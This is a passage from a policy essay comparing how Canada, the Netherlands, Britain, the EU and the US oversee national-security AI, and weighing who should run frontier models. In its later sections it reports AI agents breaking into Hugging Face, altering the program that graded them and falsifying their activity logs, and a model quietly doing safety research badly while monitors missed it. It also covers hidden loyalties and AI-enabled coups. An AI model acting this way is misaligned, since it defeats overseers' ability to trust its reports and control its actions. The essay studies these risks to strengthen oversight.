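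If CAISI had run the test, it could have told the manufacturer about the flaw immediately, without having to consider a foreign ministry. But the NSA sits on the taskforce that CAISI uses for national security testing, so the NSA might well have learned about the flaw before the fix was ready.

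## How do other democracies oversee the same activity under different operators?

GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA, decides which software flaws to reveal and which to keep secret. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who is outside GCHQ, reviews how it makes those decisions. The Commissioner's staff also inspect MI5's phone taps and police forces' undercover work. Parliament made the Commissioner responsible for a set of activities, whichever public body carries them out.

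Most American oversight is organised by agency, so a programme that moves to another agency also gets different overseers. Oversight can instead be organised by activity, such as wiretapping, hacking or using a database, and cover everyone who does it. The United States does this in some cases. The surveillance court rules on wiretaps for both the FBI and the NSA, and until 2019 President Obama's order on counting drone deaths covered the CIA as well as the military. Canada, the Netherlands and Britain organise oversight by activity much more, though each still ties some of it to a list of agencies, and several of the worst gaps are in that part of their oversight.

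### Why Canada replaced its reviewer

From 1984, Canada had a review committee for one agency, the Canadian Security Intelligence Service (CSIS). The Communications Security Establishment (CSE), which intercepts foreign signals, later got its own reviewer, but the border agency had none.

In 2002 American officials detained Maher Arar, a Canadian engineer, as he changed planes in New York. They sent him to Syria, where his jailers tortured him and held him for about a year. The committee could examine what CSIS had done, but not the actions of the federal police, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which had supplied inaccurate information about him. Following the case across agencies required a public inquiry. In 2006 the judge who led it, Dennis O'Connor, recommended that reviewers be able to share information and investigate together.

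Parliament did not go further until 2019, when it created the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA). NSIRA replaced the CSIS committee and can review CSIS, CSE and the national security work of any other federal department, according to the NSIRA Secretariat's *2024-2025 Annual Report to Parliament on the Access to Information Act*. For example, it has examined how the border agency and the armed forces run informants. At the border agency, it found a sound legal framework, but also gaps in governance and two cases that may have broken the law.

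NSIRA's main work on AI began on 27 October 2025, when it wrote to 13 ministers, including the prime minister, to say it would examine how departments define, use and govern AI in national security. It published the letter as *Review of the Use and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* (2025) and sent copies to the heads of CSIS, CSE, the RCMP, the armed forces, the tax agency and the food inspection agency. NSIRA is entitled to see everything these organizations hold, including classified and legally privileged material, except Cabinet confidences, and it may inspect some of the technical systems. In the United States the closest equivalent would be a GAO audit, but GAO has long struggled to get access to the intelligence agencies.

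NSIRA's review started early enough to be useful. CSIS planned to pilot AI tools for transcription and translation in early 2026, according to CFJC Today's *How Canadian agencies are embracing AI tools to defend national security* (2026). But NSIRA described the review as a baseline for later work and does not appear to have published any findings.

NSIRA has a legal right to documents but hasn't always been able to get them. In December 2025 it was still complaining of "institutional resistance" (Malone, 2025, *6 years on, Canada’s intelligence watchdog says it still struggles to access*). It is also short of money, and the NSIRA Secretariat's *Quarterly financial report for the quarter ended September 30, 2025* warned that it would have to cut staff, which could mean fewer reviews. NSIRA can only recommend changes. An independent Intelligence Commissioner can block some activities that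 ministers have authorised, but only those of CSIS and CSE. The Commissioner made 14 decisions in 2025, the most in any year so far (rdnewsnow, 2026).

NSIRA's mandate is also limited to security matters. It can review the RCMP's use of a face-matching tool to catch a spy, but other bodies oversee detectives who use the same tool in a fraud case.

### One Dutch law for two services

The Netherlands has a civilian intelligence service, the AIVD, and a military one, the MIVD. A single law has governed both since May 2018. Each service generally needs a minister's permission before it uses a power such as hacking, and a small independent commission called the TIB then decides whether that permission is lawful. If the TIB decides it isn't, the operation can't go ahead. A second body, the CTIVD, later reviews what the services did.

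The law lets both services analyse data automatically but forbids them to act against a person based solely on the result. Having one reviewer also makes it easy to compare the services. When CTIVD (2021) studied automated tools for searching open sources, it described each service's practice and then how the two differed.

The CTIVD's most relevant recent work concerns bulk datasets, which are large collections of personal data mostly about people who are not, and never will be, of interest to the services. Its *Toezichtrapport over verwerking van bulkdatasets door de AIVD en MIVD* (2026), published in June, reviewed how both services handle such data and warned that AI could make the data more useful and the intrusion worse. It found that staff had been able to see restricted data without authorisation, which was unlawful, although the services had detected and reported most of these cases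 themselves. The CTIVD found no sign of improper algorithms in the handful of datasets it studied closely. This is only mildly reassuring, because staff were using those datasets to look up particular people or numbers, a much simpler task than having a model search for unknown threats.

Two other findings matter more for AI. The logs showed who had searched which data, but often not whether that person was entitled to at the time, because rules changed and staff moved between departments. Some departments had also exempted themselves from the safeguards by classing their work as "support", a category that can include using personal data to improve models. They set no access rules for this data and ignored the legal limits on how long to keep it. The services replied that only a few employees could reach it. The CTIVD accepted that this gave reasonable protection in practice, but found no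 legal basis for the exemption and called the use unlawful. So even services under a single law had avoided part of it by relabelling their work, much as the Pentagon could with "operational preparation of the environment". But here a reviewer caught them and published the finding, in a report with no secret version or annex.

The Dutch system has a gap because it covers the two services by name. In 2020 the newspaper *NRC* revealed that an army unit had been gathering and analysing data about Dutch society during the pandemic. The unit lacked a legal basis for handling personal data and, because it did not belong to the MIVD, was outside the CTIVD's remit. The defence minister stopped its work.

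Advance approval also takes time, and the services complained that waiting for the TIB slowed them down against state hackers. A temporary law, in force since July 2024, moved some checks to the CTIVD, which can watch an operation as it unfolds and order it to stop. Bert Hubert, the TIB's technical expert, had resigned in 2022 over the plan because he thought it would gut the commission's role. Supervision during an operation suits a fast AI agent whose behaviour nobody can fully predict in advance, but only if the supervisor can keep up with it.

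### Six hundred British public bodies

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 regulates the main ways in which public bodies secretly obtain communications, such as interception and hacking. The most intrusive methods need approval first from a minister or police chief and then from a judge at the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), a process known as the double lock. IPCO oversees about 600 public authorities. In 2024 it authorised more than 300,000 applications, nearly all for records such as who called whom, and carried out 393 inspections, according to its *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025).

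IPCO (2025) focuses mainly on whether AI lets a public body investigate more people and whether it changes how far the body intrudes on them. Its inspectors now ask about AI that helps draft warrant applications, analyses data or manages its deletion, including AI features in ordinary office software. Six outside experts advise the office, and some have joined inspections at MI5, GCHQ and London's police. The 2024 report describes these questions but contains no answers yet.

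IPCO can ask several agencies the same question at once. In 2023 it had MI5 and GCHQ check their laptops, USB sticks and similar devices, and both found that a considerable number were missing. Some of the missing devices may have held top secret material, though most were encrypted or needed a PIN.

The agencies and their ministers can still frustrate the Commissioner, Sir Brian Leveson, in several ways. In July 2024 the Foreign Secretary refused to show him documents behind certain secret authorisations, the first such refusal by any public authority. Leveson made a formal demand to the next Foreign Secretary and got the papers in September. He also found that MI5 and GCHQ had disregarded a paragraph of an official code when they asked companies for data. The government then deleted the paragraph. Leveson had conceded that following it strictly would be unworkable, so there was a practical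 reason for this, but governments seldom remove a rule after an overseer finds that agencies have disregarded it.

The most serious failure concerns an MI5 informant known as Agent X. MI5 told the courts, and IPCO twice, that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying who its informants are. In fact, one of its people had departed from the policy when speaking to a BBC journalist. IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026) describes the failures as serious and systemic. "Failings of candour undermine the entire basis of oversight and accountability", Leveson said. MI5 has started making changes, which IPCO is monitoring.

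In the UK, people who think a public body has spied on them unlawfully can go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which Parliament created in 2000. A complaint costs nothing, and the complainant doesn't have to prove that the spying took place. By contrast, in 2013 the US Supreme Court turned away lawyers and journalists who challenged NSA surveillance because they couldn't show that it had affected them. The Tribunal hears cases against both the police and the intelligence agencies. In 2015 it ruled that GCHQ's secret rules for receiving data from the NSA had been unlawful. In 2021 it found that the police had violated the rights of Kate Wilson, an activist whom an undercover officer had deceived into a relationship, and it later awarded her about £229,000. Complainants who lose are usually told only that the Tribunal has made no determination in their favour, which can mean that the spying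 was lawful or that there was none.

### What Parliament and the public can see

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) oversees a list of organisations. The government has since set up security teams in departments that are not on the list. The ISC has complained for years about this gap in oversight, which it now describes as "significant - and widening" (ISC, 2025). Ordinary committees cover those departments but aren't equipped to scrutinise secret work.

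The ISC also has weaknesses unrelated to its list. It has no right to demand information about current operations, though ministers sometimes agree to provide it. Its staff depended on the Cabinet Office, parts of which the committee oversees, and in 2024 the Cabinet Office cut their number from about 15 to nine. A minister said in April 2026 that the department had agreed to the money and staff the ISC wanted, according to Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee* (2026).

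The public sees less of British spying than Americans see of theirs. Britain's Freedom of Information Act doesn't apply to MI5, MI6 or GCHQ. Asking another department rarely helps, because the Act also exempts information that was supplied by, or relates to, a listed security body. The list includes the National Crime Agency, which investigates organised crime. *Section 23*, guidance from the regulator, the ICO, explains that officials don't have to show that disclosure would do harm. The US exemptions for the CIA are wide, but a requester can take the agency to court, as the ACLU did over drones.

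Britain's register of government algorithms also makes this division. Departments must publish a record of any tool that significantly influences decisions about people or deals directly with the public. But the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) exempts bodies outside the Freedom of Information Act, so the intelligence agencies don't have to publish anything. The Ministry of Defence must publish records, whereas the Pentagon can keep its whole AI inventory private. The ministry can still withhold details on defence or security grounds, or an entire record if a tool's existence is secret.

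For the departments it covers, the British test is better than the American one. A tool counts if it "meaningfully assists" a decision, even if it only scores or sorts cases. A department couldn't keep a tool off the register by arguing, as American agencies have, that the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision.

### When the purpose switches the rules off

The EU takes a third approach, in which the rules apply depending on what a system is used for. Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". The Act therefore doesn't cover a system that a police force or contractor uses only for national security work, but it does cover one that a defence ministry uses to screen job applicants.

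The EU's AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places like railway stations, except for a few purposes such as finding a kidnapping victim or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, the country needs its own law allowing it, and the police normally need advance approval from a judge or an independent authority.

Next, the domestic security service borrows the system to look for foreign spies. The cameras and software are the same, but the Act, including its requirement for a judge's approval, no longer applies. It wouldn't apply even if police officers ran the searches for the service. National law may impose its own checks, which are strict in some countries.

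When the police get the system back from the service, it comes under the Act again and whoever uses it must make sure that it complies, according to the Act's recitals, which guide its interpretation. That could be difficult if the service had retrained the software on classified photographs, because the police might be unable to document the training data, as the Act's rules for high-risk systems will require once they take effect.

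The word "exclusively" should prevent some abuse. If the security service's searches also supply the police with burglary suspects, the purpose is no longer exclusively national security. The EU's top court also held, in a 2022 case about phone records, that even particularly serious crime is not the same as a threat to national security, so a government can't just relabel a drugs investigation as national security. But the Act doesn't require anyone to tell a regulator when the purpose changes, so a regulator would first have to discover that the cameras had been used for something else.

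An American agency can avoid the civilian AI rules by moving a model to a classified network. Under Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act, moving the model doesn't change whether the Act applies, though describing the work differently might.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened its own AI convention for signature in 2024. It binds only governments that ratify it, and it covers public authorities and companies acting for them. Governments don't have to apply it to activities that protect national security, though those activities must still respect international law, including human rights. National defence is excluded entirely. The convention is slightly stronger on paper than the AI Act because its security exception comes with a condition. In practice, the older European Convention on Human Rights probably constrains governments more, since people can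 take a state to court under it. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights found fault with Britain's bulk interception, partly because no independent body had approved it in advance.

### What it costs to follow the activity

A Canadian drone programme or AI system that moved from CSIS to the armed forces would keep the same reviewer, so the operator would gain less by relabelling the work. The reviewer could also compare how two operators use the same AI model, which no committee of Congress is well placed to do.

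Overseers that cover many agencies examine each one in less depth. When Senate staff watched a month of CIA drone strikes, they looked at one agency and one kind of operation. NSIRA's modest staff covers every federal department with a security role. IPCO's budget fell by about 4% in 2025 while requests for communications records kept rising, and it has warned that further cuts could mean fewer or shallower inspections.

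When a single reviewer oversees every agency, an agency has only one body to mislead. In the Agent X case, though, MI5 misled the High Court and the Tribunal as well as the reviewer, because all three relied on its word. Having several overseers therefore helps only if they get their facts from different sources. Unlike these reviewers, Congress can also refuse to pay for an operation, as it did when it blocked the transfer of the drone programme in 2014.

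### The botnet case: British operators

In Britain, the police or the National Crime Agency would need formal authorisation to use the AI agent to access other people's computers, and GCHQ would need a minister's authorisation. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO) oversees both, and its inspectors could ask either operator for the agent's log and test results. If the job went to the National Cyber Force, which GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence run together, Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee could also ask about it, though it has no right to demand answers while the operation is under way. An attack that the armed forces carried out alone in wartime would probably fall outside IPCO's remit.

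If the agent wiped the foreign clinic's patient records, the clinic could complain to the Tribunal without knowing which agency was responsible, or even whether it was British. The Tribunal's judges can read the secret files and order compensation. But it is less settled how far British human rights law protects people abroad, so the clinic might still lose. If it did, the Tribunal would not tell it whether GCHQ had ever been inside its computers.

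## Who should run the most advanced systems?

The British, Dutch and Canadian reviewers check operators that their governments chose long ago, for reasons unrelated to AI. Nobody in the United States has formally chosen an operator for frontier models. Companies train the models and use them first, and agencies then buy or borrow copies. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that the industry had to improve its models more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the direction. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is difficult because a company can slow itself down but not its rivals.

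Other people want to change who is in charge. Some would transfer the training of models, others would transfer control over their use, and one of the best-known proposals would mostly add a regulator.

### The options and their supporters

President Trump favours voluntary promises and competition between companies. He has resisted calls for more government oversight, including calls from Amodei, Altman and Musk, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

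A stricter version would let companies keep running the systems but give a regulator power over them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes how this regulation could grow in stages. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, and later need its approval for them. Data centres would report how customers use their chips. Eventually regulators could block a release. Companies that refused to comply would lose access to the most advanced chips. This is practical only because training a frontier model takes so much computing power that regulators would have just five to ten companies to watch. Belfield concedes that the case would be much weaker if developers found a way to train these models with far less computing power.

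The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on 23 September 2026, would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to regulate other organisations' systems, not to run its own. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders), lists duties that include monitoring and supervising the removal of dangerous capabilities. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get approval before releasing it. The bill would also permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, "including by overthrowing or undermining the U.S. government".

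*Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that nobody could work on systems trained with 10^25 or more calculations until the department is fully staffed and has set its rules. By Belfield's figures, the 2023 model GPT-4 already used twice that. Empty posts in the Pentagon's Responsible AI office mean fewer checks on the military's systems, but under this bill, empty posts at the department would prolong the pause. A government that wanted to resume work quickly would therefore have a reason to hire.

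Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objected that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban, including the ability to deceive people or modify its own functions. Employees of several AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress has not passed it.

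The Energy Department already has a national AI programme. In November 2025 President Trump ordered it to launch the Genesis Mission, which connects the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can train scientific models and run AI agents on them. The order compares the effort to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. A month later the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The mission is meant for scientific discovery, but the same laboratories could host a frontier model. The order requires yearly reports to the president but not to Congress.

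People who want the Pentagon to have a larger role usually see AI as a race with China. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at nearly any mental task (quoted in Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The commission did not say which department should run the programme, but it wanted the defence secretary to give the AI industry's supplies top priority. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the government would eventually have such a project, and that companies might work for it much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin work for the Pentagon.

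Few people publicly propose that an intelligence agency take the lead. The case for it would rest on secrecy and the NSA's technical skill. The NSA's deputy director has asked for access to every model, which is much less than asking to control them.

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should bring frontier development into one national project, but works out how to make such a project safer. Belfield proposes that the United States, allied governments and companies start with a joint pilot project, put in more money if it goes well, and gradually absorb the remaining projects. Belfield expects a joint effort to be more legitimate and harder to misuse than one owned by a single state or technology company, and expects access to scarce chips to persuade partners to join.

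### Abuses of power used to need helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, makes the main argument for caring who runs these systems. It starts by observing that a leader who wants to seize or abuse power has always needed many people to cooperate. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament building. Lawmakers got in anyway and within hours voted 190 to 0 against the decree. A special forces commander later testified that he had not carried out an order to drag them out.

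Many people have also gone along with abuses of power. In 1973 President Nixon ordered the firing of the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. Public reaction to the resignations then forced Nixon to accept a new prosecutor. The CIA ran its interrogation programme for years with the help of many employees. Needing helpers therefore doesn't prevent abuse, but it slows abuse down and makes it more likely that someone will disclose it.

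The next premise is that capable AI can replace the helpers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes:

- A head of government or a military commander could swap staff for AI systems that obey only that person.
- Whoever builds a system could give it a hidden loyalty that tests do not detect.
- A small group could keep for itself abilities that nobody else has, for instance in hacking, persuasion or weapons design.

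It is already plausible that AI systems could replace human staff for work on computers. No human directed the individual steps when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, according to a United Nations scientific panel whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise. It is much less plausible that AI could replace people in using physical force, since a president who wanted to arrest legislators today would still need police officers or soldiers. The nearer danger is probably that a government could use AI to read critics' messages or search millions of records for a pretext to prosecute them, which used to take many analysts, any of whom might object.

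### Can the system itself refuse?

If fewer people take part, fewer can refuse or report what they have seen. This affects each kind of operator, because a soldier's duty to disobey a clearly unlawful order, an intelligence officer's right to take an urgent concern to the inspector general, and an engineer's freedom to resign and call a reporter all depend on a person knowing what is going on.

The Forethought report recommends building systems that refuse unlawful orders. A model that reliably refused to help with a coup could be more dependable than a frightened junior officer. But somebody has to decide which orders are unlawful. Anthropic trained Claude to refuse some tasks, and two appeals court judges counted the refusals as a reason for the Pentagon to doubt the model. An operator that dislikes a model's refusals can also retrain it or buy another one.

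Open refusal also differs from doing bad work because overseers can't review a model's objection, even a sound one, unless they can see it. When a soldier openly disobeys, a court-martial can decide whether the order was lawful. GPT-6 Astra did some safety research badly without openly refusing it, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this.

Another reply is that software can log more of its work than people do, but the value of a log depends on who writes it. The United Nations panel found that the OpenAI agents had altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Company engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. They had full access, so an outside overseer with occasional access would probably have taken longer.

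### Outside overseers and the case for secrecy

If checks inside the operator weaken, outside overseers have to do more of the work, and operators differ in how many they have.

Some officials would object that openness helps thieves, and that a stolen model could be as dangerous in another government's hands as in a rogue official's. Belfield reported in 2024 that no AI company could reliably keep out criminal gangs or corrupt insiders, by a standard the RAND Corporation had set. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that RAND also concluded private firms might be unable to stop a determined foreign state without government help. The risk of theft is a strong reason to guard the files that make up a model and vet the staff who handle them, but a weak reason to hide that a programme exists or to keep its approvals from cleared overseers, since neither piece of information would help anyone copy the model.

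Companies may be no easier to check than agencies, and this is largely true of systems they run internally. But company staff risk less by talking to the press than intelligence officers do, and a judge can order a company to hand over documents without facing a claim of state secrets, at least until the government intervenes. These differences are a reason to worry more about operators whose overseers all work in secret, though they don't justify trusting companies with unlimited internal use.

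AI could also let a small oversight office that now samples a few hundred decisions review all of them. The office would need a model from a source other than the operator, because a hidden loyalty in the system under review might also be in a model the operator supplied.

### One project or several?

A single project would be easier to oversee. Inspectors would have one set of buildings and records to examine, and security staff would have fewer copies of the system to protect. Hastings-Woodhouse adds that one project could set a single threshold for pausing without worrying that a domestic rival would carry on. Companies do worry about this, and Anthropic's safety policy at the time of her report allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a less careful competitor overtook it.

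Anyone who captured a single centralised project would have the best models, and no rival could match or examine them. Hadshar and Davidson leaned against centralising in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), largely because it would concentrate power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers.

Rivals also prompt one another to look for problems. Anthropic found the intrusions by its own models when it searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts after OpenAI's disclosure. A single project would have no competitor's disclosures to learn from. It would also compete with its own overseers for staff. Hastings-Woodhouse expects it might absorb most of the companies' employees, and suggests recruiting its board from independent research groups and the government's testing centre, all of which are small.

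Competition also has a downside for accountability. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the Pentagon replaced it within months. Having several suppliers makes it harder for one person to control everything, but it also makes it easier to get around any one supplier's refusal.

The choice depends partly on whether an accident caused by a race or abuse by a leader seems likelier. The risk of a race favours a single project, while the risk of abuse favours several. One reason to favour several for now is that a government can merge them later if racing becomes intolerable, but splitting up a single project would require the consent of whoever controlled it, who would have the most to lose.

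### Legal duties and working overseers

The five accountability questions apply to each option. An operator can do well on them on paper and still have too few people checking it, so the last column of the table describes the condition of its overseers.

| Option | Permission and duty to tell | Who can inspect, judge and impose consequences | Condition of the overseers in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
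| Competing companies, current rules | Anything lawful; reports to California and soon New York, and to the EU for models on its market | State officials, the European AI Office, courts | New and mostly untested |
| Companies under a new AI department | Plans before development, approval before release | The department, with prison terms of up to 20 years for some violations | The department does not exist |
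| Energy Department laboratories | Civilian law, but the budget office's AI rules apparently omit the laboratories' own uses | Inspector general, GAO, Congress, and courts in some cases | Long experience with secret technical work, little with AI |
| Pentagon | Military orders; Congress hears mostly after the event | Commanders, military courts, inspector general, defence committees | Testing office cut by more than half; Responsible AI office mostly empty |
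| Intelligence agency | Executive orders and findings; Congress usually hears of covert action first | Inspector general and two committees | Little technical expertise; privacy board down to one member |
| One national project | Whatever Congress writes | A board and special inspector general, if Congress creates them | Would compete with the project for experts |
| Allied partnership | An agreement plus each partner's own law | Several legislatures and reviewers | Unknown; partners' secrecy rules can keep reviewers out |

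An intelligence agency is the worst choice to run the most advanced models. It has strict duties for covert action, but almost all of its overseers work in private and depend on the agency for their facts. The Pentagon has more overseers, but it has lost many of the people who did the checking. It needs its own AI systems for fighting, which is a reason to let it run copies but not to make it the only holder of the best model.

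If the government has to run a frontier model itself, the Energy Department is probably the best existing choice. Its laboratories have secure computers and cleared scientists, and it is a civilian department without a spy agency's general exemption from public records law. Two inexpensive changes would help a good deal. The budget office could extend its AI safeguards to what the laboratories do for themselves, and Congress could require the Genesis Mission's yearly report. But the department also designs nuclear weapons, so its scientists would bring a habit of secrecy.

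If allies ran the system jointly, more legislatures would have a stake in it, but each country's overseers might see only their own part. Intelligence partners usually share material on condition that the recipient does not pass it on, and governments have sometimes applied that rule to their own reviewers. The allies could fix this by agreeing to give one joint inspectorate access to everything.

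Having several companies train new models, under a regulator that can see how they use those models internally, seems the least risky arrangement at present. The United States has the companies but lacks such a regulator, and a weak one would leave most of the problem unsolved.

### Safeguards for any operator

A few safeguards would be useful whichever option is chosen, and most have working precedents in other fields. The newest is a register of frontier AI deployments.

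Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that every programme using frontier systems, including military ones, keep a decision register. Before anyone acts on a decision, an entry would record who supplied the evidence, who objected and what they said, who decided, and whether the operator could still reverse it. Someone would add the outcome later. An outside supervisor would read the full entry, and the public would read a summary. Officials could classify an entry's contents but never its existence. Each AI agent would also have a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions it needs for that purpose, and an expiry date.

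Civilian agencies already publish an inventory of their AI uses, and the Biden framework required a secret one for high-impact national security uses. The government has also published its total intelligence budget since 2007, without the details. None of these gives the public an entry for each secret programme. Intelligence officials would object that an adversary could learn something even from a count, for example if the CIA's total suddenly doubled. Publishing totals by department and giving committees the individual entries would reduce the risk. It is harder to decide what counts as one deployment, since one approved model might run thousands of agents. Three of the four people who proposed the register have an interest in it because they work on tools for this kind of decision review, but Congress could test the idea at little expense by making a few programmes' funding depend on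 keeping a register.

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that Congress give a civilian board of technical experts binding power over a national AI project. Staff would have to persuade a supermajority of the board that it was safe to start training, to continue after the first stage, to use the model internally, and to give it more permissions. Any worker could halt a training run immediately, but a longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people. The person who receives requests to pause would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

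The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has binding powers, while the board that oversees the Energy Department's weapons plants can only make recommendations. Legal authority alone is not enough. The Swiss bank regulator had broad authority over Credit Suisse and used much of it, but Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that it never took the strongest step before the bank collapsed in 2023. Members of an AI board could also be dismissed, since President Trump has already removed most of the privacy board.

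A more serious gap in the board's remit is that it could stop a model that might escape, but would have little authority over a president who wanted to use a technically safe model against opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse limits the board, as far as possible, to technical safety and leaves strategic uses to other officials, partly so that the board itself does not become too powerful. Hastings-Woodhouse's report does not cover the risk that a government project would concentrate power. Addressing the gap would require a separate check on uses, such as the presidential approval and notice to Congress that Ashley Deeks has suggested for the riskiest ones.

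Outside testers would need security clearances and money that the operator can't withhold. NASA has a separate team, with its own managers and budget, check software whose failure could kill astronauts. JASON, a group of academic scientists, has advised the government on secret technical questions since 1960. The Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON in 2019, and the group continued because another agency gave it a contract. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose paying AI supervisors from a pooled fund, so that no laboratory pays the people who examine it. They would also let a supervisor stop certain actions, such as releasing agents from a closed test environment.

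Logs are the simplest technical safeguard. A separate system should write them, because the agent has something like a motive to make its own record look good, and the operator should not be able to edit them. American securities rules have long required brokers to keep records in a form that nobody can quietly rewrite or erase. AI operators could do the same and send a copy to the inspector general as the work proceeds. The Dutch reviewers' experience suggests that logs should also record whether each person had permission at the time, because the logs they had often showed only who had searched.

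The last safeguard is to have one body approve a system and another use it. Police officers have to ask a judge for a warrant, and Congress eventually separated the promotion of nuclear reactors from their licensing. For AI, a civilian tester could certify a model's limits before the Pentagon or the NSA deployed it. A wartime exception would be necessary, but the operator should have to record each use of it in the register.

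### The botnet case: an entry in the register

Suppose Cyber Command had to register the AI agent before sending it to clean the infected computers abroad. The entry would name an officer as the agent's owner and give its purpose as removing one kind of malware. The agent would be allowed to delete only that malware's files, and it would stop after 30 days unless someone renewed it. If a military lawyer had asked what would happen to the hospital systems on the list, the entry would include the question and the answer.

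The public would learn only that Cyber Command had one more frontier deployment that quarter. The defence committees could read the entry immediately. At present, how soon the committees hear depends partly on who controls the botnet, and Cyber Command may not know that when the operation begins.

If the agent then wiped the clinic's patient records, an investigator could compare the permissions in the entry with a log that neither the agent nor the command could alter. But the clinic would still not know what had happened unless Congress let the supervisor who found the damage notify it, as the FBI must try to notify the owners of hacked computers it searches under a warrant.
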